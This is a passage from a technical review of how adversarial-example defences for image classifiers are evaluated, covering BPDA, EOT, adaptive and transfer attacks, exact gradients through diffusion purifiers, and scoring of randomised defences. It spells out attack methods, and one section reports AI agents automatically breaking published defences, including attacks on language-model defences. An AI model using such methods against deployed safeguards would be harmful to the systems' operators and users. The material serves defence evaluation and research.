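Guo and colleagues had credited much of their filters' strength to randomness that the attacker couldn't see. BPDA and EOT together removed all of that strength, even at the smallest attack budget in the original tests. The developers of random resizing had attacked a small, fixed set of random patterns and called a broader attack computationally impossible, but EOT made that broader attack possible. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one. Its developers had dismissed an attack through the whole process as needing too much computation and being too prone to vanishing gradients, but BPDA avoided both problems by skipping the process in the backward pass.

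Two other defences in the study resisted attack better. Against Defense-GAN, BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images of handwritten digits, which are easier to classify than CIFAR-10 images. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues below what its developers had claimed. It still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a budget of about 8/255, and adding PixelDefend to such a network did not make it more robust.

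Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of misleading gradients, including that random guessing finds errors the gradient attack misses and that a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because the signs don't cover every case.

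Carlini, Athalye and colleagues then wrote a guide to good practice, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They call an adaptive evaluation the most important section of any paper that proposes a defence, and describe success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as an "absolute bare-minimum". Carlini and Wagner had tested that case in 2017 only to show that some defences failed even there, and they later regretted not making that purpose explicit. The guide includes a long checklist, but they warn that a worthless defence could pass every item on it.

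Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet when they examined thirteen recent defences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, they got past every one with existing techniques. The attacks in the original papers had usually been copied from work on another defence, or were too complicated to work well.

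Mixup Inference looked robust because its developers' adaptive attack was too weak. The defence blends the input with several other pictures and averages the classifier's scores over the blends. Under attack by someone unaware of the defence, the classifier still labelled 63.4% of images correctly. The developers' adaptive attack reduced this to about 57%, but it averaged several finished perturbations, each from an ineffective attack. Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the blending at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same classifier scored 42.5% without the defence, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from weak attacks.

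ME-Net cleans an image by deleting random pixels and rebuilding the image from the rest. Its developers tested it with BPDA but computed each gradient from a single random deletion, which made the attack weak. Averaging each gradient over 40 deletions cut accuracy from 35% to 15%. The developers also combined the cleaner with adversarial training in a second version, but they trained it against the weak attack, so it did not learn to resist strong ones. That version scored 32%, while adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network over 40%.

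### Four versions of Sabre

Sabre cleans the input and passes it to an adversarially trained classifier. The paper, published at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major computer security conference, did not include an adaptive attack. Some of the reported results were impossible. Accuracy was given as about 93% at an attack budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every picture into the same plain grey.

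Carlini found the cause in the evaluation code, which applied BPDA to a cleaner that already had a good gradient. Changing one line to use the real gradient reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero. The developers responded with a new version that rounded the pixel values. It used a smoothed form of rounding whose gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. BPDA was the right method for this version, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, although the target was a model that Carlini had trained from the published code.

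A third version used ordinary rounding, which made the gradient zero and raised the apparent accuracy to 90%. Accuracy fell back to zero when the attack was made without the rounding and then tested with it. In the fourth version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of each step, and accuracy fell to 4%.

The fixes were tiny, but each suited only one version. Using BPDA hid the first version's weakness but exposed the second's. Tramèr and colleagues state the general point as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it.

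### Do real attackers know the defence?

One objection to adaptive attacks is that few systems will face an attacker with full knowledge of the cleaner. A company doesn't have to reveal which cleaner it uses, or that it uses one at all. Sabre's developers also told Carlini that they had never meant it to withstand future attacks, only the ones in their paper.

The usual argument for assuming that the attacker knows the defence is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything except the key is public. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply it to defences in their 2019 guide. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and cannot be worked out by sending queries. Random noise drawn afresh for each image meets both conditions. The choice of cleaner is a poor fit, because a defender who replaces the cleaner has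 to find another, test it and accept its effect on clean accuracy.

The worst case is also worth testing when no attacker exists. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack that searches for failures has a much better chance.

Keeping the cleaner secret would still help if an attacker who guessed the wrong one failed. The transfer experiment by Wang and colleagues, described above, tests this directly, because the attacker practised on a substitute, the light diffusion cleaner, and could not query any of the eight defended systems.

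The attacks succeeded on an average of 79.5% of images, ranging from 58.0% to 96.2% depending on the cleaner. PGD on the classifier alone succeeded on an average of 16.5% of images against the same eight cleaners. Hiding the cleaner therefore gave some protection, but far less than the grey-box test would suggest.

The success of an attack depends heavily on which cleaner the attacker uses as a substitute. Attacks made through a simple averaging filter succeeded every time against that filter but on only 7.4% of images against DiffPure. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak cleaner leaves many ways to influence the classifier, most of which a stronger cleaner removes. An attacker therefore needs a strong substitute, which is not hard to get because the best-known diffusion cleaners are public.

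Two features of the design may have made transfer easier. First, the classifier was always the same, so the results don't show what happens when the attacker has to guess the classifier as well as the cleaner. The shared classifier can't fully explain the transfer, because the averaging filter did not work as a substitute against DiffPure. Second, four of the five diffusion cleaners had the same basic noise setting as the substitute. The fifth, MimicDiffusion, had a very different setting, but the attacks still succeeded against it on 80.8% of images.

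A grey-box result is still a valid claim about a particular attacker, provided that it is labelled that way. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues insist that anyone trying to refute a defence must stay within the threat model its developers stated. If a paper claims only that a cleaner stops PGD attacks made on the bare classifier, an adaptive attack doesn't refute that claim. Some recent work reports both measures under separate names. For example, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports that JPEG compression scored 40.0% in the grey-box test and 8.3% in the adaptive one.

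### Which changes the attacker may make

Robust accuracy also depends on $\mathcal{S}$, the set of allowed changes. Most papers limit how much each pixel value can change because this limit is simple and easy to check. However, it poorly matches what people notice, and the same defence can get very different results under other limits.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, tested diffusion cleaners with both kinds of limit. They reasoned that ordinary attacks change each pixel sharply compared with its neighbours, and that this fine pattern is what the cleaner's noise drowns most easily. A smooth change, spread over many neighbouring pixels, should survive better. Their attack passes the image through a chain of blurring filters $F_\theta$, in which every pixel has its own adjustable weights $\theta$, and solves

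$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\;\; \ell\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\;+\;c\,\max\big\{\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x,\,F_\theta(x+\delta)\big)-\tau,\;0\big\}.$$

The first term falls as the defended system becomes less likely to give the right label. The second is a penalty with weight $c$ that applies only when the perceptual distance LPIPS exceeds $\tau$, which Kassis and colleagues set to 0.05. The attack has no limit on how much it changes any single pixel, so it can change some pixels a lot where people are unlikely to notice.

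In the test of the smooth attack, the defence had the advantage of cleaning each image several times and taking a majority vote. DiffPure still kept only 2.7% and 3.1% of CIFAR-10 images correct with two different classifiers, and none of the ImageNet images with any of three. A second diffusion cleaner, GDMP, scored between 0% and 0.4%. Against the per-pixel attack, under the usual limits of 8/255 and 4/255 and also with a majority vote, DiffPure had kept 39.5% on CIFAR-10 and about 30% to 33% on ImageNet. The vote doesn't explain the drop, because more votes tend to help the defence, and the CIFAR-10 vote used 128 cleanings against the smooth attack but only 10 against the per-pixel one.

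These figures weaken one of the main arguments for cleaners, which is that a diffusion model trained on no particular attack should protect against all of them. They do not refute a claim about changes of up to 8/255, because the smooth perturbations can exceed that limit. Adversarial training did not solve the problem either, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.8% with an adversarially trained classifier. How serious the result is depends on whether people notice the changes. Kassis and colleagues took the threshold of 0.05 from earlier work and did not run a new study with human viewers.

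### Can AI agents write the attacks?

Adaptive attacks are considered laborious to design. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate them, because each defence needs its own analysis. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) still describes them as needing significant manual effort and insight for each new defence. A developer who has spent months on a cleaner may see designing a good attack on it as a second research project.

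Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could attack defences on their own. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and got 51 implementations from 46 papers to run. They also included 24 defences from a self-study course, which had rewritten real methods to be short and clear. The agent received the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and had to produce perturbed versions of the images. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its value on clean images.

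The best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and broke 11 of the 51 defences. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the course exercises, breaking 18 of the 24. Later in 2025, the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the exercises.

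The Claude 3.7 agent got 31 of the 51 research defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and completed PGD on 11. The largest loss came at the first stage, which mostly involves dealing with messy code. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow. A defence's own developers don't have this difficulty, because they already have working code and know what each part does. The agents also had a weakness more central to attacking defences. When gradients existed but pointed in a useless direction, they never found the right fix.

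These results come from models that are now well over a year old, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so *AutoAdvExBench* gives a lower bound on what agents can do in late 2026. In newer work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents designed attacks that beat more than 30 published methods, and argues that this kind of automated research should be the minimum standard for testing a defence.

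Labour is therefore a weak excuse for leaving out an adaptive attack, since even the early agents cost between about $0.50 and $4 per defence in model fees. A successful attack by an agent shows that the defence is not robust, but a failed one does not prove robustness, because any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Computing time is a better excuse for not running the full attack on a diffusion cleaner, but it doesn't excuse skipping adaptive attacks altogether. Wang and colleagues' attack took only 2.3 minutes per image, or about 19 hours for 500 images, because it worked through a light substitute for the cleaner. A developer without the computing time for the full attack can run one like this and report the result as a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. A long attack time doesn't count in the defence's favour. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence that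 takes ten seconds per image to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

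## Whether the attack used correct gradients

An attacker who knows the cleaner also needs its gradient. For a diffusion cleaner, plain backpropagation takes more memory than most GPUs have, so for several years researchers attacked these defences with approximate gradients. Many of the approximations were poor, and some code meant to compute exact gradients had bugs. Both problems inflated the defences' robustness scores.

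### The memory an attacker needs

With plain backpropagation on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB of GPU memory. If memory grows in proportion to the number of steps, DiffPure's hundred steps would need roughly 200 GB at the same settings. GDMP would need even more, because it cleans each CIFAR-10 image four times, with 36 steps each time.

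Du, Hill and Cai (2026) measured this growth in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, using an energy-based cleaner, one CIFAR-10 image and a 16 GB GPU. Memory use rose linearly with the number of steps, and the calculation no longer fitted in memory after 150 steps, while the defence they wanted to test takes 1,500.

People who add protective perturbations to their own pictures face the same obstacle. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces AntiPure, a method designed to make perturbations that survive cleaning and then spoil the training of an image generator on the picture. AntiPure does not backpropagate through the cleaner because the chain of computations is so deep. Instead, it disrupts the diffusion network's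 prediction at one randomly chosen noise level at a time.

Generators trained on celebrity pictures that had been protected with AntiPure and then cleaned in 40 short rounds produced faces with a similarity of 0.61 to the real person, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier protection and 0.69 for unprotected pictures. AntiPure's lower similarity is a small gain in protection, but a picture owner who could use the full gradient might do better.

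### BPDA, the adjoint method and the surrogate process

BPDA, described above, needs the least compute of the approximations because it usually skips the cleaner in the backward pass. It barely works against DiffPure. Lee and Kim found that the classifier still labelled 81.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under BPDA, compared with about 90% without an attack.

The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used for DiffPure, treats cleaning as a continuous path instead of a series of steps. Let $h(x,t)$ be the direction in which the cleaner moves image $x$ at time $t$, leaving out the random noise, and let $a(t)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at that time. Then

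$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} a .$$

The classifier supplies the value of $a$ for the cleaned image, and a numerical solver works back from there to the start of the path. The solver recomputes the image at each step, so it stores only the current image and gradient. The equation is exact, but the solver takes finite steps, so its recomputed path can drift from the one the cleaner took. When that happens, the gradient is computed for the wrong images.

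Lee and Kim compared gradients from the adjoint method and ordinary backpropagation on SODEF, a defence that uses a differential equation to pull inputs towards stable points. Under AutoAttack, SODEF classified 57.8% of images correctly with adjoint gradients and 49.3% with ordinary ones. The same classifier without SODEF scored 53.7%. The adjoint attack therefore made SODEF appear to improve robustness, although SODEF slightly reduced it.

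Lee and Kim's alternative is the surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones. Their attacker adds noise exactly as DiffPure does, removes it in 20 steps instead of 100, and backpropagates through those 20. The evaluator still uses all 100 steps to score the finished adversarial image. Under the same PGD attack, the classifier with DiffPure got 74.4% of images right when the attacker used adjoint gradients and 46.8% when it used surrogate ones. Coarser surrogates weakened the attack, with accuracy at 50.1% for 10 steps and 62.9% for 4.

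### Checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient with little memory. It saves the image at each denoising step and recomputes the activations when the backward pass needs them. Let $x_K$ be the noisy image at the start of denoising, $x_0$ the cleaned image, and $x_k$ the image with $k$ steps left. The attacker computes one gradient as follows:

1. Mix the attacked image with noise and run all $K$ denoising steps without recording activations. Save every $x_k$ and the random noise added at each step.
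2. Classify $x_0$ and compute $g_0$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $x_0$.
3. Load $x_1$, start recording activations, and recompute the step from $x_1$ to $x_0$ with the saved noise.
4. Backpropagate through this one step to get $g_1$, then delete its activations.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for $x_2$, $x_3$ and so on, up to $x_K$.
6. Multiply $g_K$ by $\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}$, the weight of the attacked image in the initial mixture.

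Steps 3 to 5 apply the chain rule one denoising step at a time:

$$g_k = \left(\frac{\partial x_{k-1}}{\partial x_k}\right)^{\!\top} g_{k-1} .$$

The GPU holds the activations of at most one denoising step at a time. The saved images accumulate, but a CIFAR-10 image takes about 12 kilobytes, so a hundred need just over a megabyte. Du and colleagues move the saved images to the computer's main memory.

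Checkpointing requires a second forward pass through every step. In the test on the energy-based cleaner, it took about twice as long as plain backpropagation for the same number of steps, but its GPU memory use stayed constant up to 1,500 steps. Long attacks remain slow; Du and colleagues needed nine days for each DiffPure experiment on 510 images, using small workstation GPUs.

### DiffPure and GDMP under each gradient

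The table shows how much the measured accuracy of two defences depends on the gradient the attack uses. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, and use the label the classifier gives after the finished adversarial image is cleaned once. The fourth column gives the number of cleanings the attacker averaged over for each gradient.

| Defence | Gradient | Attack steps | Cleanings per gradient | Accuracy |
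|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 100 | 20 | 81.45% |
| DiffPure | Adjoint | up to 100 | 10–20 | 70.64% |
| DiffPure | Earlier checkpointing | up to 100 | 10–20 | 62.11% |
| DiffPure | Corrected checkpointing | 10 | 128 | 48.05% |
| DiffPure | Surrogate | 200 | 20 | 46.84% |
| DiffPure | Checkpointing in MEFA | 100 | 20 | 43.53% |
| GDMP | Classifier only | up to 100 | none | 90.06% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 100 | 20 | 75.59% |
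| GDMP | Surrogate | 200 | 20 | 24.06% |
| GDMP | Corrected checkpointing | 10 | 128 | 19.53% |

Lee and Kim measured the BPDA and surrogate figures, Kassis and colleagues measured the corrected figures, and Du and colleagues measured the MEFA figure. The other three figures come from earlier papers. Kassis and colleagues quote the surrogate results as 48.28% and 24.53%, each one standard deviation above the average that Lee and Kim published.

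The three lowest DiffPure figures are too close to rank. Kassis and colleagues tested 256 images, so their figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The other two groups tested about 510 images each, so their figures have standard errors of about 2 points.

The rows differ in attack algorithm as well as gradient. The surrogate and MEFA attacks used PGD, whereas the adjoint attack and the other two checkpointing attacks on DiffPure used AutoAttack. When Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack with surrogate gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.6%, almost 17 points higher than under PGD. They recommend PGD with averaged gradients for diffusion cleaners, even though AutoAttack is the standard for adversarially trained networks.

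Kassis and colleagues attribute the 14-point gap between the earlier and corrected checkpointing attacks to errors in the earlier gradients. Their attack also averaged many more cleanings per gradient, which could explain part of the gap. A second comparison controls for this by repeating the earlier attack with 20 steps, 10 cleanings per gradient, and its stricter scoring rule, under which an attack succeeds if any of 20 cleaned copies of the image is misclassified. Correcting the gradients lowered accuracy from 56.3% to 30.9% for DiffPure and from 41.0% to 10.6% for GDMP.

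Attacks that use surrogate gradients are slightly weaker than attacks that use exact ones. For DiffPure with a larger classifier and a majority vote over ten cleanings, Kassis and colleagues measured 43.8% accuracy under attack with surrogate gradients and 39.5% with exact ones. Du and colleagues found a gap of about 7 points on single cleanings, although clean accuracy was lower in their surrogate test (80.0%) than in their exact-gradient test (88.8%).

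Du and colleagues found that, on the same hardware, an attack on DiffPure took about 4 minutes per image with the surrogate, 18 with checkpointing and 23 with the adjoint method. The surrogate is therefore a sensible choice for a quick first test. There is little reason to use the adjoint method, because it is slower and weaker than checkpointing.

Incorrect gradients can also mislead developers about which designs work. GDMP guides diffusion cleaning by nudging the image towards the input at each step, so that the content survives. Lee and Kim tested it without guidance and with two kinds of guidance, based on squared pixel differences and on SSIM. Under BPDA, all three versions scored between 74.0% and 75.6%, so guidance seemed harmless. With surrogate gradients, GDMP scored 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% with guidance based on squared pixel differences and 6.9% with guidance based on SSIM.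 Guidance preserves the attacker's changes along with the content, which the BPDA results did not show.

### Errors in checkpointed attacks

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the recomputed steps match the original ones and the backward pass includes every way the input affects the output. Kassis and colleagues examined earlier attack programs and found that they violated these conditions in several ways.

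One error comes from rounding. A diffusion network takes the current time $t$ as an input. The software library torchsde, which many researchers use to run the cleaner, converts the starting time into its own number format before counting down. If the recomputation uses a different format, the two counts round differently and drift apart, so the network receives slightly different times. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, the resulting error was more than 90% of the size of the true gradient for $t^*$ of 0.03 or more. At DiffPure's setting of 0.1 it was 100%, the same error as replacing the gradient with zeros. Kassis and colleagues think it likely that several earlier attacks used torchsde and had this problem.

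A program can also draw new noise during the recomputation instead of replaying the original noise, so the recomputed image differs from the one computed first. This hardly matters for plain DiffPure, because each step adds the noise and the gradient doesn't depend on it. It can matter a great deal for guided cleaners, whose guidance may also use random draws. Even with the same noise, GPU software may choose a different routine for the same calculation the second time, but this changed a DiffPure gradient by less than 0.01%.

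Guidance causes a more serious error. A simplified step of GDMP is

$$x_{k-1} = D(x_k) - s\,\nabla_{x_k} G(x_k, x),$$

where $D$ is the ordinary denoising step, $G$ measures the distance between the partly cleaned image and the input $x$, and $s$ sets the strength of the guidance. The input affects the result through the initial noisy image and again at every step through $G$. Basic checkpointing follows only the first route. The guidance term is also a gradient itself, so backpropagating through it requires second derivatives, which standard software doesn't keep by default. When Kassis and colleagues left these terms out of a GDMP gradient, the relative error grew steeply with the number of steps and exceeded $10^4$ at 36. To their knowledge, no earlier attack had included them.

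Correct gradients also removed the apparent advantage of some specialised attacks. One of these, DiffAttack, adds a separate loss at each denoising step to disrupt the cleaning. With corrected gradients, DiffAttack and AutoAttack both reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 39.5%, by majority vote over ten cleanings. On ImageNet with the classifier DeiT-S, DiffAttack was the weaker attack, leaving accuracy at 42.2%, compared with 32.8% for AutoAttack.

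Kassis and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a standard attack is enough. They prove that averaging exact gradients over many cleanings estimates the gradient of the overall probability of a wrong label. Each attack step can therefore shift the whole distribution of cleaned images towards errors. This is possible because the denoiser is itself a neural network whose output depends on the attacked image. Developers had expected the denoiser to return any input to the range of natural images, leaving an attacker only the classifier's weaknesses to look for. Only experiments can show how far an attacker can shift the distribution within a given budget.

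### Other cleaners tested with better gradients

MimicDiffusion depends on guidance even more than GDMP does. It generates a picture from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide, so an attack that omits the guidance terms has no meaningful gradient. Its developers reported 92.67% accuracy under adaptive attack on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing terms, averaged each gradient over 128 cleanings, and reduced the accuracy to 2.73% with the same type of classifier, WideResNet-28-10.

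The scoring rule changed as well as the gradient. For the 2.73% figure, an image counts as beaten if any of 128 cleanings leads to an error. Accuracy by majority vote over the 128 cleanings was 25.78%, which is a fairer comparison with the original figure. A majority vote usually favours the defence compared with a single cleaning, so the better attack probably accounts for at least 67 points of the 90-point drop. Wang and colleagues also found MimicDiffusion weak in the transfer experiment described above.

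DISCO uses a network that is not a diffusion model to predict the clean colour of each pixel from the surrounding image. Its developers tested it with BPDA, as if it had no usable gradient. Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 47.18% with BPDA and 0% with ordinary backpropagation, which needed no special memory-saving method. Carlini found the same mistake in the first version of Sabre.

The result for an energy-based defence is harder to interpret. The defence, which Hill had helped to develop before his work on MEFA, changes the image over 1,500 steps:

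$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U\big(x^{(k)}\big) + \eta z_k .$$

Here $U$ is a network that gives implausible images a high score, $\eta$ is the step size and $z_k$ is random noise. The original test used BPDA and found 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Du and colleagues report 6.08% with exact gradients, but for a different network, which they had retrained with smooth activation functions (the simple curves a network applies between its layers).

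They did this because the original network's activation function consists of straight-line pieces. Its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the gradient of each cleaning step depends on the second derivative of $U$:

$$\frac{\partial x^{(k+1)}}{\partial x^{(k)}} = I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2 U\big(x^{(k)}\big) = I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The exact gradient of the original cleaner is therefore the same as the BPDA gradient, and checkpointing gives the attacker nothing new.

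The fair comparison is on the smooth network, where accuracy under attack was 49.8% with BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients. This drop is strong evidence that BPDA had overstated the robustness of this kind of defence. It doesn't prove that the original network is equally weak, and Du and colleagues measured 53.5% accuracy when they repeated the BPDA attack on the original. An attacker could create the perturbation on the smooth network and use it against the original, much as Carlini attacked Sabre without its rounding step.

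### Checks that expose a failed attack

Accuracy under attack should fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. *Keep It Real* tests learned image-compression networks as cleaners, with a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, and one of its results fails this check. With the Hyperprior network, accuracy was 79.2% on clean images. After 400 steps of white-box PGD, it was still 79.1% at a budget of 2/255 and 77.8% at 16/255.

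Replacing the gradient with random noise tests more directly whether it contains useful information. When noise replaced the gradient through Hyperprior, accuracy at 16/255 was 76.6%, so the real gradient was no better than noise. An attacker with more knowledge should also do at least as well as one with less, but at 4/255 the white-box attack left 78.8% of images correctly classified, while an attack on the classifier alone left 48.8%. Hyperprior was weak, as accuracy fell to 1.0% when the attackers trained a second network to imitate it and used that network's gradients.

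Once an attack has enough steps, running more of them should make little difference. *Keep It Real* reports accuracy at 4/255 for a compression network called CRDR, set to produce realistic images:

| Steps of PGD | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 36.1% |
| 50 | 23.3% |
| 100 | 20.8% |
| 200 | 19.9% |
| 400 | 19.2% |

A ten-step test would have overstated the result by about 17 points. The curve has nearly levelled off by 200 steps, which suggests that more steps would do little to strengthen this attack, though a different attack could still do better.

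Evaluators should also check the code of checkpointed attacks. Kassis and colleagues compare every recomputed image with the one from the first forward pass and require an exact match. Du and colleagues compare their gradients with those from plain backpropagation where memory allows, and report that the two agree to within about one part in a million.

Comparing images would reveal wrong times or new noise, but it wouldn't reveal that guidance terms were missing, because leaving a term out of the backward pass doesn't change the images in the forward pass. To catch that error, the evaluator can fix the random draws, change the input very slightly, and check that the loss changes by the amount the gradient predicts. This test needs only two forward passes and works for a cleaner of any length.

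An attack can pass all these checks and still be weak. The original energy-based cleaner, for instance, has an exact gradient that would pass the numerical test almost everywhere, but this gradient does not show how the cleaner responds to larger changes.

### Does realistic compression resist correct gradients?

*Keep It Real* presents evidence that some cleaners are hard to attack even with correct gradients. A compression network discards detail and then rebuilds the picture. Networks trained for realism replace the discarded detail with plausible new detail, such as new leaf textures on a tree. The compression network CRDR has a setting that controls how strongly it favours realism, so the experiment can compare two versions of the same network.

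After 400 steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 7.7% at low realism and 19.2% at high realism. Part of the difference comes from clean accuracy, which was 46.1% at low realism and 62.0% at high, but the high-realism version also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy (about 31%, compared with 17%). MRIC, another network with adjustable realism, was also more accurate at high realism under ten steps of PGD, with 39.0% compared with 26.7% at low realism.

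*Keep It Real* argues that realism does not improve robustness by making gradients misleading. Accuracy for the high-realism version of CRDR fell to 1.3% at 16/255, so its gradients were useful to the attacker. At 4/255, white-box PGD also did much better than attacks that replaced the cleaner's gradient with the identity or with the gradient of an imitation network. The loss was about equally rough around attacked images in both versions, with a standard deviation of 0.33 at low realism and 0.32 at high realism. If realism worked by disrupting gradients, the loss should have been rougher at high realism.

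These tests make it unlikely that realism adds much gradient masking, but they don't rule out masking in both versions. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.05 for the classifier alone, so adding CRDR made it about six times more variable at either setting. At a budget of 16/255, the imitation network's gradients sometimes worked better than the true ones, which suggests that the true gradients are not always the best guide. The defence's failure at a large budget shows that the gradients contain some useful information, but not that PGD finds most of the errors at a small budget.

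The main results in *Keep It Real* also rely on short attacks. The paper describes CRDR's robustness as comparable to that of diffusion cleaners because CRDR kept 35.9% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, against 38.7% for DiffPure. After 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy is close to half its ten-step figure. An older adversarially trained network with about the same clean accuracy scored 33.2% at the same perturbation budget. That test used far fewer than 400 steps, but extra steps usually reduce accuracy less for networks with simple gradients.

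*Keep It Real* reports that placing the high-realism version of CRDR in front of eleven leading robust classifiers lowered the accuracy of every one, although a cleaner that removes perturbations might be expected to help adversarially trained classifiers too. Lee and Kim saw the same effect with a diffusion cleaner on CIFAR-10, where one adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 69.0% to 58.2%. The loss of detail seems to hurt these classifiers more than the cleaning helps them.

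Realism probably makes attacks harder, since the comparison changed little else about the cleaner. But most of the apparent robustness in the ten-step tests was due to the limits of the attacks. The remaining 19.2% at 4/255 may include some real robustness, but it is only an upper bound, and the uneven loss around attacked images is good reason to expect a better attack to lower it.

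## Scoring a defence whose output is random

DiffPure uses random noise, so the label for an attacked image can change from one cleaning to the next. Liu and Wei found that this noise caused about 170 times as much variation in the cleaned image as input changes of the size an attacker is allowed to make. Each attacked image therefore has a probability of being classified correctly, and researchers turn these probabilities into an accuracy in at least five ways.

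### Five scores

Let $x_i'$ be the attacked version of image $i$. The evaluator cleans it $N$ times with independent random draws $r_{i1},\dots,r_{iN}$ and records whether each cleaning leads to the correct label:

$$c_{ij}=\mathbf{1}\big[f(T_{r_{ij}}(x_i'))=y_i\big].$$

For $n$ test images, the five scores are:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| One cleaning | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_{i1}$ |
| Average over $N$ | $\frac{1}{nN}\sum_i\sum_j c_{ij}$ |
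| Worst of $N$ | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_j c_{ij}$ |
| Majority vote of $N$ | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{mode}_j\, f(T_{r_{ij}}(x_i'))=y_i\big]$ |
| Expected classifier | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k F_k(x_i')=y_i\big]$ |

In the last row, $F_k(x)=\mathbb{E}_r[f_k(T_r(x))]$ is the classifier's score for class $k$, averaged over all possible random draws. Evaluators can't compute this average exactly, so they approximate it by averaging the scores from many cleanings of $x$.

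The first two scores estimate the same quantity, but averaging over $N$ cleanings gives a less noisy estimate. Under worst-of-$N$ scoring, an image counts as beaten if any of its $N$ cleanings leads to an error. A majority vote takes the most common label, so the correct label can win with less than half the votes if the errors are spread over several wrong labels. The expected classifier averages the classifier's scores instead of counting labels, so a cleaning that makes the classifier very confident carries more weight. For a defence with no randomness, all five scores are equal.

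Suppose that each cleaning of an image leads to an error with probability $p=0.1$. The chance of at least one error in ten independent cleanings is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10}\approx 0.65 .$$

A majority vote of eleven can go wrong only if at least six cleanings lead to errors, ignoring split votes, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{11-k}\approx 0.0003 .$$

The effect of voting reverses when most cleanings fail:

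| Chance of error in one cleaning | At least one error in ten | Six or more errors in eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | below 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.0003 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | over 0.99 | 0.75 |

Two defences with the same average accuracy can behave very differently. A defence that always gets the same 60% of images right scores 60% on every measure. A defence with a 60% chance of getting each image right on each run also averages 60%, but its worst-of-ten accuracy is 0.6% and its majority vote of eleven is right on about 75% of images.

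### Attackers who try again

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one error. It calls the resulting weakness the Nag Factor. If a random defence is right on an image with probability $q$, it is right on all of $N$ tries with probability $q^N$, which falls as $N$ grows unless $q$ is 1 or 0. A defence that reuses the same random draws gives the same answer every time, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating the image.

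Voting over many random outputs reduces the advantage an attacker gains from repeated tries but doesn't remove it. Lucas and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. Even with 100 copies per vote, accuracy fell as the attacker made more tries, whereas it stayed the same when the noise was fixed.

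*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to diffusion cleaners, testing each image with ten cleanings and reporting both average and worst-of-ten accuracy. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure averaged 91.0%, but its worst-of-ten accuracy was 76.6%. Repetition alone therefore lowered accuracy by more than 14 points, so a worst-of-ten result under attack should be compared with the 76.6%, not with ordinary clean accuracy.

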